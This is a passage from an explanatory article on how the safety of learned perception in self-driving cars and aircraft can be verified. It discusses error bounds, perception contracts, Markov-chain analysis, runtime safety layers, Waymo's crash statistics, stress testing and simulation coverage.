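The list of hazards also has to be complete. For the leftover allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest using a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. Those crashes involved human drivers, and automated vehicles can crash in other ways, as the Cruise case showed. The worked example leaves the allowance blank and covers only missed detections, not position errors such as placing a stopped car in the wrong lane.

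The test data must also resemble the situation. The frames showed both moving and stopped cars ahead, and the team assumed that a car's motion makes no difference to a detector that processes one frame at a time. All the frames came from fair-weather driving around one German city, so the bound does not cover rain or darkness.

Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of dangerous perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error causes a crash. This is valid only if the two are independent, a further assumption that they state explicitly. Heavy rain can violate it by making detectors miss more cars while also causing more sudden braking.

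The crash estimate in their example also depends heavily on what counts as one error. In 1.4 hours of lidar recordings, a detector made three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Oboril and colleagues counted each frame as an error and estimated about 25 minutes between serious crashes. Counting each miss as one error would give about two and a quarter hours. The researchers acknowledge that treating every frame as a new situation is unrealistic and plan to include the duration of errors in later work.

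Finally, the derivation holds for only one vehicle. ISCaP's figure of 14 misses depends on the tracker, the planner and the car's unusually weak brakes. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the shortest dangerous interruption would be about 0.93 seconds, or ten frames, and a crash would take 19 misses. The bound for the same detector on the same data would then be several hundred times lower. A software update that made the tracker drop objects sooner would raise it.

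Retraining the detector requires less rework because the hazards, situations and test sets stay the same. Engineers only need to measure the new miss rates and recalculate.

### Letting a planner weigh the errors

Deriving a pattern by hand for every hazard takes a lot of work. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, use a planner to judge which errors matter. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how far the two predictions differ. The score, called PKL, adds up

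the sum, over possible positions x, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

for each moment in those four seconds. P is the prediction from the true objects and Q the one from the detections. A perfect detector scores 0.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner can only stop or go. Given the true objects, it assigns stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses a pedestrian and that probability falls to 10%, the score is 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car across the street and the probability falls to 88%, the score is 0.002. A conventional metric might count each of these as one miss.

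People seem to agree with PKL's ranking. Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score ranked two sets of errors in opposite order of danger, and 79% of 730 survey responses matched PKL's order. However, some comments suggested that respondents had misunderstood the task, and the team doesn't propose PKL as the only measure of a detector.

PKL measures how much a detector's errors change the plan, not how much harm they could cause. In the stop-or-go example, a phantom pedestrian that lowers the probability of "go" from 90% to 10% also scores 1.76, although stopping unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than driving at someone. The score also depends on the planner that computes it. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that this planner isn't given the car's route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether to turn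 left or right. PKL can rank two detectors, but it has no threshold below which a detector is safe enough.

Kaul and colleagues measure missed vehicles and phantoms (detections of vehicles that aren't there) in physical units, without using a planner. For a missed vehicle, they calculate how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid it at each moment of the miss, and take the maximum. For a phantom, they add up the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. One system produced fewer phantom cars than another, 36,239 against 40,172, but the total speed lost by braking for them would have been about 50% higher. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the team's thresholds for a critical error.

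Many errors above the thresholds may also be harmless, because the collision check ignores lanes and can flag a car on the opposite side of the road. In one dataset, about 90% of the critical missed cars were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding failures worth investigating, "not safety certification".

The scores also come from recordings, in which the car follows the same path whatever the detector outputs. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a metric that also needs no planner, but checks it against the collision rate of a simulated vehicle that drives using its own detections.

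## Can the whole vehicle be verified instead of the detector?

Safety requirements are much easier to write for a car than for its detector. Seshia and colleagues stated the goal of automatic emergency braking in one line, and the requirement for lane keeping is just as simple. In a lane 4 metres wide, the middle of the car's front axle must stay within 2 metres of the lane's centre. (A stricter version would allow for the car's width.) Such a requirement can be written without defining a lane marking in pixels, and an engineer can work back from it to how accurate perception has to be.

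Even for the whole vehicle, some requirements need qualifying. Nobody can prove that a car will never hit anything if other road users can do anything, because someone could step out a metre in front of it. A provable requirement has to assume limits on what others do, such as how hard the car ahead can brake.

### From the state of the car to the next state

In closed-loop operation, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next. If x is the true state of the car (its position, heading and speed), its state one time step later is

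f(x, g(h(x, e))).

Here h is the camera and the network together, which turn the true state x and the surroundings e, such as light, weather and road surface, into an estimate of where the car is. The controller g turns that estimate into steering and braking, and the physics f determines where the car goes.

Engineers have code for g and good formulas for f. For h, they have no formula for how rain and low sun change an image, and no verifier that can handle most of the networks that process the image. The methods below differ mainly in what they substitute for h.

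### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* replaces h with a bound. For every true state x, it gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Engineers also choose a region R of safe states in which they want the car to stay. They then have to establish two things:

- **Correctness:** from any state in R, any estimate in M(x) leads the controller to a next state that is also in R.
- **Conformance:** in any state in R and any permitted surroundings, the real network's estimate lies in M(x).

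If both hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it.

As a simplified example, suppose that at each step a controller moves the car back towards the centre of the lane by half the estimated offset. If the true offset is d and the estimate is z, the new offset is d − z/2. Let R contain all offsets of up to 1.2 metres on either side. The estimate is acceptable if d − z/2 lies between −1.2 and 1.2, which means

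2d − 2.4 ≤ z ≤ 2d + 2.4.

For a car in the centre, any estimate between −2.4 and 2.4 metres is acceptable. For a car 1.2 metres to the right, the estimate must lie between 0 and 4.8 metres, so the network may overstate the offset by up to 3.6 metres but understate it by no more than 1.2. A limit on average error would not distinguish between overstating and understating.

Pedestrian detectors lack this kind of situation-dependent output condition. It is possible here because the controller is known and perception outputs one number instead of a list of boxes.

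### Keeping a car in its lane

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues built such a contract for a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and ordinary code converts them into an offset and a heading error. A standard controller uses these two numbers to steer.

The team considered offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings up to 15 degrees off, and divided this region into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula to the network's estimates, which allows for any consistent bias in them. They then found the largest circle around the formula's prediction in which no estimate would make the controller increase a combined measure of offset and heading error. Finally, they used CBMC, a tool that checks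 C programs, to confirm that the controller code and a model of the car's motion met this condition for every estimate inside the circles.

That established correctness. The team then measured conformance as the share of the network's estimates on test images that fell inside the circles. The share was over 90% in several of the smallest cells but very low in others, including those in the middle of the lane. The condition requires that the car's error never grow. A perfectly centred car has no error to reduce, so almost any perception mistake breaks the condition, even though the car is in the safest possible position. This is stricter than requiring the car to stay in its lane, which explains part of the shortfall.

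When an estimate falls outside the circle, the proof doesn't cover that step, but the car doesn't necessarily leave the road. The 90% figure depends on the test images, which were spread evenly over positions in the lane, three kinds of straight road and two light levels. When the team tested on two-lane roads alone, the scores rose. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a probability that the car is safe, because nobody knows how this mixture of images relates to real driving.

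### Landing by camera

The landing system in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from touchdown, at a height of 120 metres. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

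The team used an algorithm to find light conditions in which this was provable. The algorithm fits a contract to sampled estimates, then computes every position the aircraft could reach given any estimates the contract allows. If some of those positions lie outside the boxes, it divides the starting region, drops the light conditions in which perception is least accurate, and tries again. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for the remaining conditions.

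One group of conditions that the algorithm dropped had almost normal daylight, but sun glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. When the team simulated ten landings in dropped conditions, the aircraft left the boxes in eight. In effect, the algorithm uses the safety requirement to derive part of the operational design domain, which developers otherwise set by judgment.

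The proof of safety requires every estimate to conform to the contract, but the team aimed for 90%. It measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples, which gave 99.9% confidence that the true share was above the target, provided that future states and light conditions follow the same distribution. The team then simulated 30 landings in the permitted conditions. All 30 aircraft stayed inside the boxes, although one left the region that the calculation had allowed. Across the landings, 98.6% of the estimates conformed, but about 410 did not, an average of nearly 14 per landing.

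### The step that rests on data

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) explain in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that researchers check conformance on data instead of proving it because perception is too complex and depends on the environment in too complicated a way. Their experiments show what happens when conformance fails.

A contract starts from the true state, which isn't available while a car is driving, so one method reverses the contract for use on the move. Given an estimate, it works out a set of true states that could have produced it, picks the riskiest one, and passes that to the controller. If the camera puts the car ahead at 30 metres, but such estimates can also occur when the true distance is 22 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 22.

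The team tested this in a driving simulator with three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, which makes 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With a YOLO detector and LaneNet, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. With the correction, it completed 33 of those 45 safely, and those 33 runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

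In the 12 scenarios it could not rescue, the true state lay outside the computed set at some point. A neural network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates computes that set, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data. One learned component is therefore compensating for the errors of another, and the safety proof applies only when the set contains the true state. Failures also depended on the steering controller, with nine of the 12 occurring under one controller and none under another, although the perception networks were identical.

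In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed using a verifier to bound a network's output, then using that bound in a proof about the controller. They bounded the output of a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, but demonstrated the controller proof on a separate example because the method was not yet efficient enough to combine the two steps. They also assumed that the network is exactly right on an undisturbed image, since a bound on the effect of noise doesn't limit errors the network makes without noise.

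Many published guarantees don't state what they require of perception. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offer formal guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned how the system was modelled and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. The low share is unsurprising because the survey covers many kinds of control systems, but they found sensing and perception assumptions underspecified even where a safety guarantee depended on good measurements.

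### Counting errors instead of bounding them

A contract can't establish the safety of a system that occasionally violates it. Probabilistic analysis can still assess the risk by estimating how often each error occurs and calculating how often the errors combine to cause an accident.

The standard test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. Analysts divide the possible positions and angles into a small number of states. For each true state s, they count how often the network gives each answer y on test images, and call that share α(s, y). The probability that the aircraft moves from state s to state s′ in one step is then

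the sum of α(s, y) over all answers y that make the controller steer from s to s′.

These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. An existing program can calculate the chance that the chain reaches an error state, which in this case means the aircraft is too far from the centreline. The network can be any size, because the analysis uses only counts of its answers.

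In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier work had pooled bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's angle correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Its mistakes in the dark are systematic. When the aircraft was slightly off the line but pointing straight ahead, the network was right for 125 dark images, but for 765 others it placed the aircraft on the line and pointing to one side.

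The team therefore built one chain for bright light and one for dark, and joined them in segments of 20 steps. The table shows the highest possible chance of straying too far over two segments. Each starting condition has at least a 90% chance of holding, and the calculation uses the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Light in the two segments | Starts on the line, pointing straight | Starts near the line | Starts far to the right |
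|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

For an aircraft that starts well, the pooled estimate of about 31% is ten times too high in daylight and far too low in the dark. The pooled chain draws each image from the whole mixture, as if the light could change at every step, so it doesn't account for darkness that persists. This is the same mistake as treating a detector's misses in successive frames as independent.

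Separate chains account for persistent errors caused by light, but not for those with other lasting causes. Within a segment, each chain still draws the error at each step independently. If a worn stretch of centreline misled the network for ten images in a row, the real risk would probably be higher than the calculated one.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for segments in an unknown order. If no kind of segment has more than a probability ε of failing, and each leaves the aircraft in a condition from which this still holds, then the chance of failure over k segments is at most

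1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε at 1%, the bound for 100 segments is 63%, so error rates must be very small for long journeys. The rule also assumes that someone has listed every kind of segment and collected representative images of each; fog, for example, would need its own chain.

### Moving the guarantee to a new place

The counted shares are uncertain. If a network is right on 180 of 200 test images, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) put such ranges into the chain and compute the chance of safety for the worst combination of values. They then collect data in a new environment and estimate how likely the error rates there are to lie within the same ranges.

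The result is a minimum success rate with a confidence level attached. In the original environment, for example, an engineer could state with 95% confidence that the system succeeds at least 70% of the time. In the new environment, the engineer keeps the 70% figure but revises the confidence to match the new data. Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting a single number, because it separates the risk of an accident from the risk that the model is wrong.

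So far the method has worked only on toy problems. In one, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it estimates with random errors. In four tests under the original conditions, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, while the guaranteed success rate was 58%. Much of this gap comes from dividing space into tiles. In a separate comparison, halving the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 99.98%. In the other problem, a benchmark in which a car must climb a hill, the guaranteed rate reached 99.91%, but the car started a few steps from the goal at top speed.

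The confidence that the model still applied was 65% to 78% in the four unchanged environments and zero in ten altered ones. The separation is clear, but the alterations were severe enough to cut the success rate to about half or less, and the team left out milder ones that it could not classify with certainty. The confidence figures are also medians over all the tiles, whereas the theorem covers a more cautious version that uses the worst tile. Peper and colleagues name scale as the method's most obvious limitation.

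### A simple detector that can apply the brakes

*Runtime assurance* leaves the learned system unverified and adds a simpler system that can overrule it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends Perception Simplex, which does this for obstacles. A conventional, non-learned algorithm groups the points of a lidar scan into objects. If it finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned system missed, the car brakes.

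Engineers can calculate from the geometry of the laser beams when this algorithm is certain to detect something. An obstacle of height y at distance x is in the guaranteed region if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be.

The region sets a speed limit. Rearranging the formula, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y once it is within (y − b)/k metres. The car has to stop in that distance. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, the condition is

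vt + v²/(2a) ≤ (y − b)/k.

The table shows the results for made-up but plausible values, with k = 0.02, b = 0.1 metres, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared.

| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 80 m | 115 km/h |
| Small child | 0.9 m | 40 m | 78 km/h |
| Person lying in the road | 0.3 m | 10 m | 33 km/h |

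With these values, a car that must always stop for a person lying in the road can't exceed 33 km/h. No speed guarantees that the car will stop for an object lower than 10 centimetres.

Unlike the proofs about detectors, this proof covers obstacles nobody has photographed. Its specification treats a person carrying a mattress as a tall object. Engineers can write the specification because it refers to an object's height and distance, not to what the object is.

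However, the safety layer establishes only that an obstacle exists. It can't tell a child from a bin, so it can't predict what either will do. It can respond only by bringing the vehicle to a full stop, and it brakes for obstacles anywhere in its field of view, including a car parked beside the lane. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, as on a motorway with a barrier between the carriageways, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

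### Using learned lanes in the safety layer

Synergistic Simplex reduces the unnecessary stops by letting the two systems exchange information. The safety layer uses lane boundaries from the learned system to sort obstacles into three zones. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action violated, such as the position of an obstacle. The planner can then propose an alternative, such as steering around the obstacle. The car brakes only if the second proposal also fails the check.

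The Uber crash in Tempe shows how using lane information could delay braking. The original design ignores labels and brakes for any obstacle in view, so it would probably have stopped the car, even though its guarantee did not cover Elaine Herzberg because of how she was moving. With the three zones, the car would have released the throttle while she was in the neighbouring lane and braked when she reached its own, about 1.5 seconds before the impact. It was then about 30 metres away and needed about 29 metres to stop at Uber's own braking limit, not counting any delay.

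Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to depend on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that using such an output leaves the car as safe as before if only the obstacle detector fails, provided that neither the output nor the detector feeds into the other. They don't let the safety layer use anything that feeds into the detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and the safety layer.

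If lane detection fails too, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a lane fault has a 50% chance of causing a failure directly and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and an unchecked obstacle fault has a 50% chance of causing a failure. When both faults occur, the chance of failure is 75% with no safety layer, 50% with the original one and 62.5% with the new one. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that can't detect its lane is unsafe anyway. That seems right for a long failure but less so for a short one. A car on a straight road can stop detecting the lane markings for a second without leaving its lane, but during that second it might fail to respond to a stopped car directly ahead.

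The two faults may also occur together more often than they would if they were statistically independent. In the team's simulated car, one network produces both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. This meets the independence condition because neither output feeds into the other, but low sun could cause errors in both at once.

### When there is no detector to check

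A contract on estimates doesn't apply to an end-to-end network that outputs only driving commands, but the requirement on the vehicle still does. A command u is safe in state x if the next state, f(x, u), stays in R, and engineers can specify that the network always chooses a safe command.

In the example of the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, almost any command is acceptable for the next tenth of a second while the car is 25 metres away. At 12 metres, the car's stopping distance from 50 km/h, only full braking is acceptable. The specification never requires the network to report her, so missing her in nine frames at the start of the approach would not violate it.

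Proving this property is as hard as before, because the proof must cover every image the car could record in state x. Engineers can instead measure how often the property holds in a simulator, which supplies the true state, or enforce it on the road with a safety layer that measures the state independently. The Synergistic Simplex experiments pair a safety layer with TransFuser++, a learned end-to-end driving network. TransFuser++ also outputs object detections and lane boundaries, which the safety layer can read. But the network has no input for constraints, so the safety layer can only brake and can't get a better plan from it. The team had to test the exchange of constraints on a different planner in another simulator.

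Intermediate outputs of this kind reveal less about an end-to-end network than about a conventional system. A conventional planner acts on the list of detected objects, so an error in the list can explain an error in the driving. In an end-to-end network, the driving command need not follow from the list. The network could draw a correct box around a pedestrian and still accelerate, and an assessor who checked only the boxes would find nothing wrong. When a command is unsafe, engineers may also be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or wrongly predicted her movement.

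In the formula h(x, e), perception depends only on the present state and surroundings, but trackers and networks that process video also depend on earlier frames. Li and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem with a racing drone that uses past images to estimate its position. They sampled along the drone's planned route so that the history would be realistic, lowered the conformance target to 70%, and measured 72.4%. For a large video network, a full description of the state would have to include the network's memory, which may be thousands of numbers with no fixed meaning.

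The state also has to contain everything the requirement mentions. Distances and speeds are easy to include. A closed lane is also easy to include in a simulator, because the engineer who builds the scene can record which lanes are closed, which makes "never enter a closed lane" simple to test. On the road, a safety layer that measures only height and distance can keep the car from hitting the cones that mark a closed lane, but it would register the gap between them as free space.

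## Can testing and road miles supply the missing evidence?

Because proofs about whole vehicles still rely on measured perception errors, a manufacturer might skip the proof and put its cars on the road, count the crashes and compare the result with human drivers. This wouldn't require anyone to define a pedestrian or a closed lane, but the cars would have to drive a very long way because the worst crashes are rare.

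### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If the rate is p per mile, the chance of n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ,

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With any rate above 3/n, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

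NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates the US rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. With one death, the upper bound on its rate would be 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the fleet would need about 465 million miles.

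*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) works through this problem for self-driving cars. To show that their death rate was no higher than the rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the rate takes far longer. To know it to within 20%, testers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at 1.09 per 100 million miles means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer.

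Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. But injury rates take far fewer miles to test than death rates. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving fleet's rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock also assumed a small test fleet, and Waymo's robotaxis have now driven almost exactly the distance that fleet would have covered in 12.5 years.

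### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on city streets without a human driver. Waymo publishes the results on its Safety Impact data hub, along with the data needed to reproduce them. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows were calculated from the published differences.

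| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |

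Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator, and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rate comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most.

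An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be roughly 74%. The other two totals are not adjusted this way, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

Chance can't explain differences this large. With only three serious crashes, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times the recorded one, but that would still be about 85% below the human figure. The pedestrian result bears most directly on perception, because a fleet whose detectors often lost nearby pedestrians would almost certainly have injured more of them.

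Waymo gives no result for deaths alone because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At the current national rate, human drivers would average about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles, so by the 3/n rule even a record with no deaths would just miss the 95% standard. This comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo instead offers simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

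The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers counted only crashes in federal reports that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81% lower than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

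Both comparisons use an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The nearest substitute is a study, cited by Waymo, of insurance claims over 25 million miles. In that study, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

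### What the crash counts can't settle

This record supports a serious argument against making certification depend on proofs. The crash counts reflect everything the cameras recorded in those 271 million miles, however strange, and everything the tracker and planner did with it. They measure harm directly, so they don't depend on a specification of a safe output. On this view, a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do is safe, even if no one can prove a theorem about its networks.

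The crash comparison is hard to dispute as a claim about Waymo's past driving on city streets. It is a much weaker basis for approving a vehicle, mainly because the evidence arrives after the decision. Waymo treats the comparison as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety case to argue beforehand that each release is safe enough. Waymo's record also can't show that another company's vehicles are safe. IIHS notes that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

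The miles also span many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer objects that the current technology may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in safety research and that most of its miles are recent. If the fleet drove 5 million miles a week, a single version would need more than a year without a death to meet the 3/n standard.

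Injury counts would reveal a change in safety sooner. At the same weekly mileage, a release that doubled Waymo's injury rate would probably stand out within about three weeks. But some dangerous faults would never show up in injury counts. The release that made cars drive past stopped school buses led to no collisions, so it would not have changed any row of the table.

A third limit is geography. The figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas with no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures exclude freeways because Waymo has too few miles on them, so they can be right even if California was also right to declare the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways in November 2026. Even the percentages for individual cities are hard to apply elsewhere, because they depend heavily on the local drivers.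 Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles between cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

Finally, a low total doesn't show which failures remain. Road miles give good evidence about common situations but very little about any particular rare one. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times. Even if they handled it correctly every time, the 95% upper bound on their chance of failing in that situation would still be about 11%.

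### Searching for likely failures

Engineers can simulate rare situations as often as they like. In scenario testing, they describe a situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and simulate it repeatedly with different speeds, distances and weather. If they choose those values at random, the car handles most of the runs easily, so researchers have developed programs that search for values that cause failures.

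Adaptive stress testing looks for the *likeliest* failures. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to a lidar system with a learned detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from a public driving dataset and used a physical model of rain to remove laser points, shift them or add false reflections. At each time step t, the search program picks a disturbance aₜ, to which the rain model assigns a probability p(aₜ). Among the sequences that end in a failure, the program looks for the one with the highest value of

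the sum of log p(aₜ) over all time steps.

This is the same as finding the most probable sequence if the disturbances are independent. Runs that end without a failure receive a large penalty, which steers the search away from them.

The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or predicted its path with even the best of five predictions ending more than 15 metres out. In simulated rain of 20 to 40 millimetres an hour, the search found a failure in 51.2% of scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. At 5 to 15 millimetres an hour, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. An existing attack that removes the laser points most important to the detector caused failures in 69.1% of scenes, but real rain is unlikely to remove those particular points.

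One demonstration, run without the rain model, shows how an error can grow between detection and prediction. The program left a vehicle's laser points unchanged for several steps, then removed 15 from the vehicle's front. The detector still found the vehicle, but its estimate of the heading changed by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. The detector would have passed a test that checked only whether it found the vehicle.

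Engineers can't tell from the search how much risk is left. The search finds one likely route to failure per scene, and there may be thousands of others whose combined probability is larger. When it finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have run out of attempts. Because the scenes are recordings, the search also can't show whether an error would have caused a crash.

### Counting situations

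A team that tests scenarios also needs to know when it has tested enough. Code coverage means little for a neural network, so engineers measure *situation coverage* instead. They list the relevant conditions outside the software, divide each into a few states, and check which combinations they have tested.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) sketches such a grid for a car camera. It has 22 factors in five groups, including misaligned lenses, ageing electronics, scratches, low light and electromagnetic interference. Removing combinations that can't occur leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the five groups. Each row then adds conditions to a requirement. For example, the detector must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in row 1.

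The numbers are manageable only if the groups are kept separate. But a scratched lens can coincide with low light and a failing power supply, and crossing all five groups gives about 80 million combinations, not counting rain, traffic or pedestrians. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave deciding which rows to test first to future work, and their paper is a proposal with no test results.

Some of the states are also defined circularly. A lens scratch counts as "high" if it impairs object detection, so a requirement that the detector work with a "high" scratch contradicts itself. Defining the state by a measurement, such as the share of the lens affected, would avoid this. A grid is also limited to the conditions somebody thought to include. This one omits reflections that make objects appear twice, and even a fuller one would probably have omitted a person lying under the bumper.

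### Stop signs within stopping distance

Test results mean more when testers relate them to what the car has to do. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, did this for stop signs at NIST, the US standards institute. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on a slippery wet surface (f = 0.25). The system has to recognise the sign before the car gets that close.

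The team ran five detectors on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, with fog, low sun, and partly hidden or vandalised signs. It averaged the detectors' confidence scores at each distance and compared the average with a threshold. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, had the worst effect. Partly hidden signs made the detectors disagree more, and adding bad weather made the results worse. Every problem grew with distance.

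These effects compound because rain that doubles the stopping distance requires the car to recognise the sign from twice as far away, where poor visibility hurts detection most. A detector could pass at 26 metres and fail at 51 on the same wet evening, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

The experiment is more useful for comparing conditions than for measuring any car's safety. The five detectors were trained on a general collection of everyday photographs rather than driving data, so a production system would probably do better. Averaging their scores can also hide a failure, because four detectors that find the sign can make up for one that misses it, and a car may be running that one. Vassilev and colleagues warn that their thresholds suit this one manoeuvre and are not a general safety standard.

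### How far to trust a simulated image

Simulation can supply enough miles, but it adds an error that more simulated miles can't reduce. A billion simulated miles without a death give an upper bound of three deaths per billion miles on simulated roads, as seen through a simulated camera. If real fog scatters light differently from simulated fog, the bound may be badly wrong on a real road, and nothing in the simulated results will show the error.

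Vassilev and colleagues think simulated data alone is not enough to train systems for high-risk environments, and they checked their findings against recordings from a test vehicle. Because the check was qualitative, it can support the conclusion that fog makes detection worse, but not a particular miss rate in fog.

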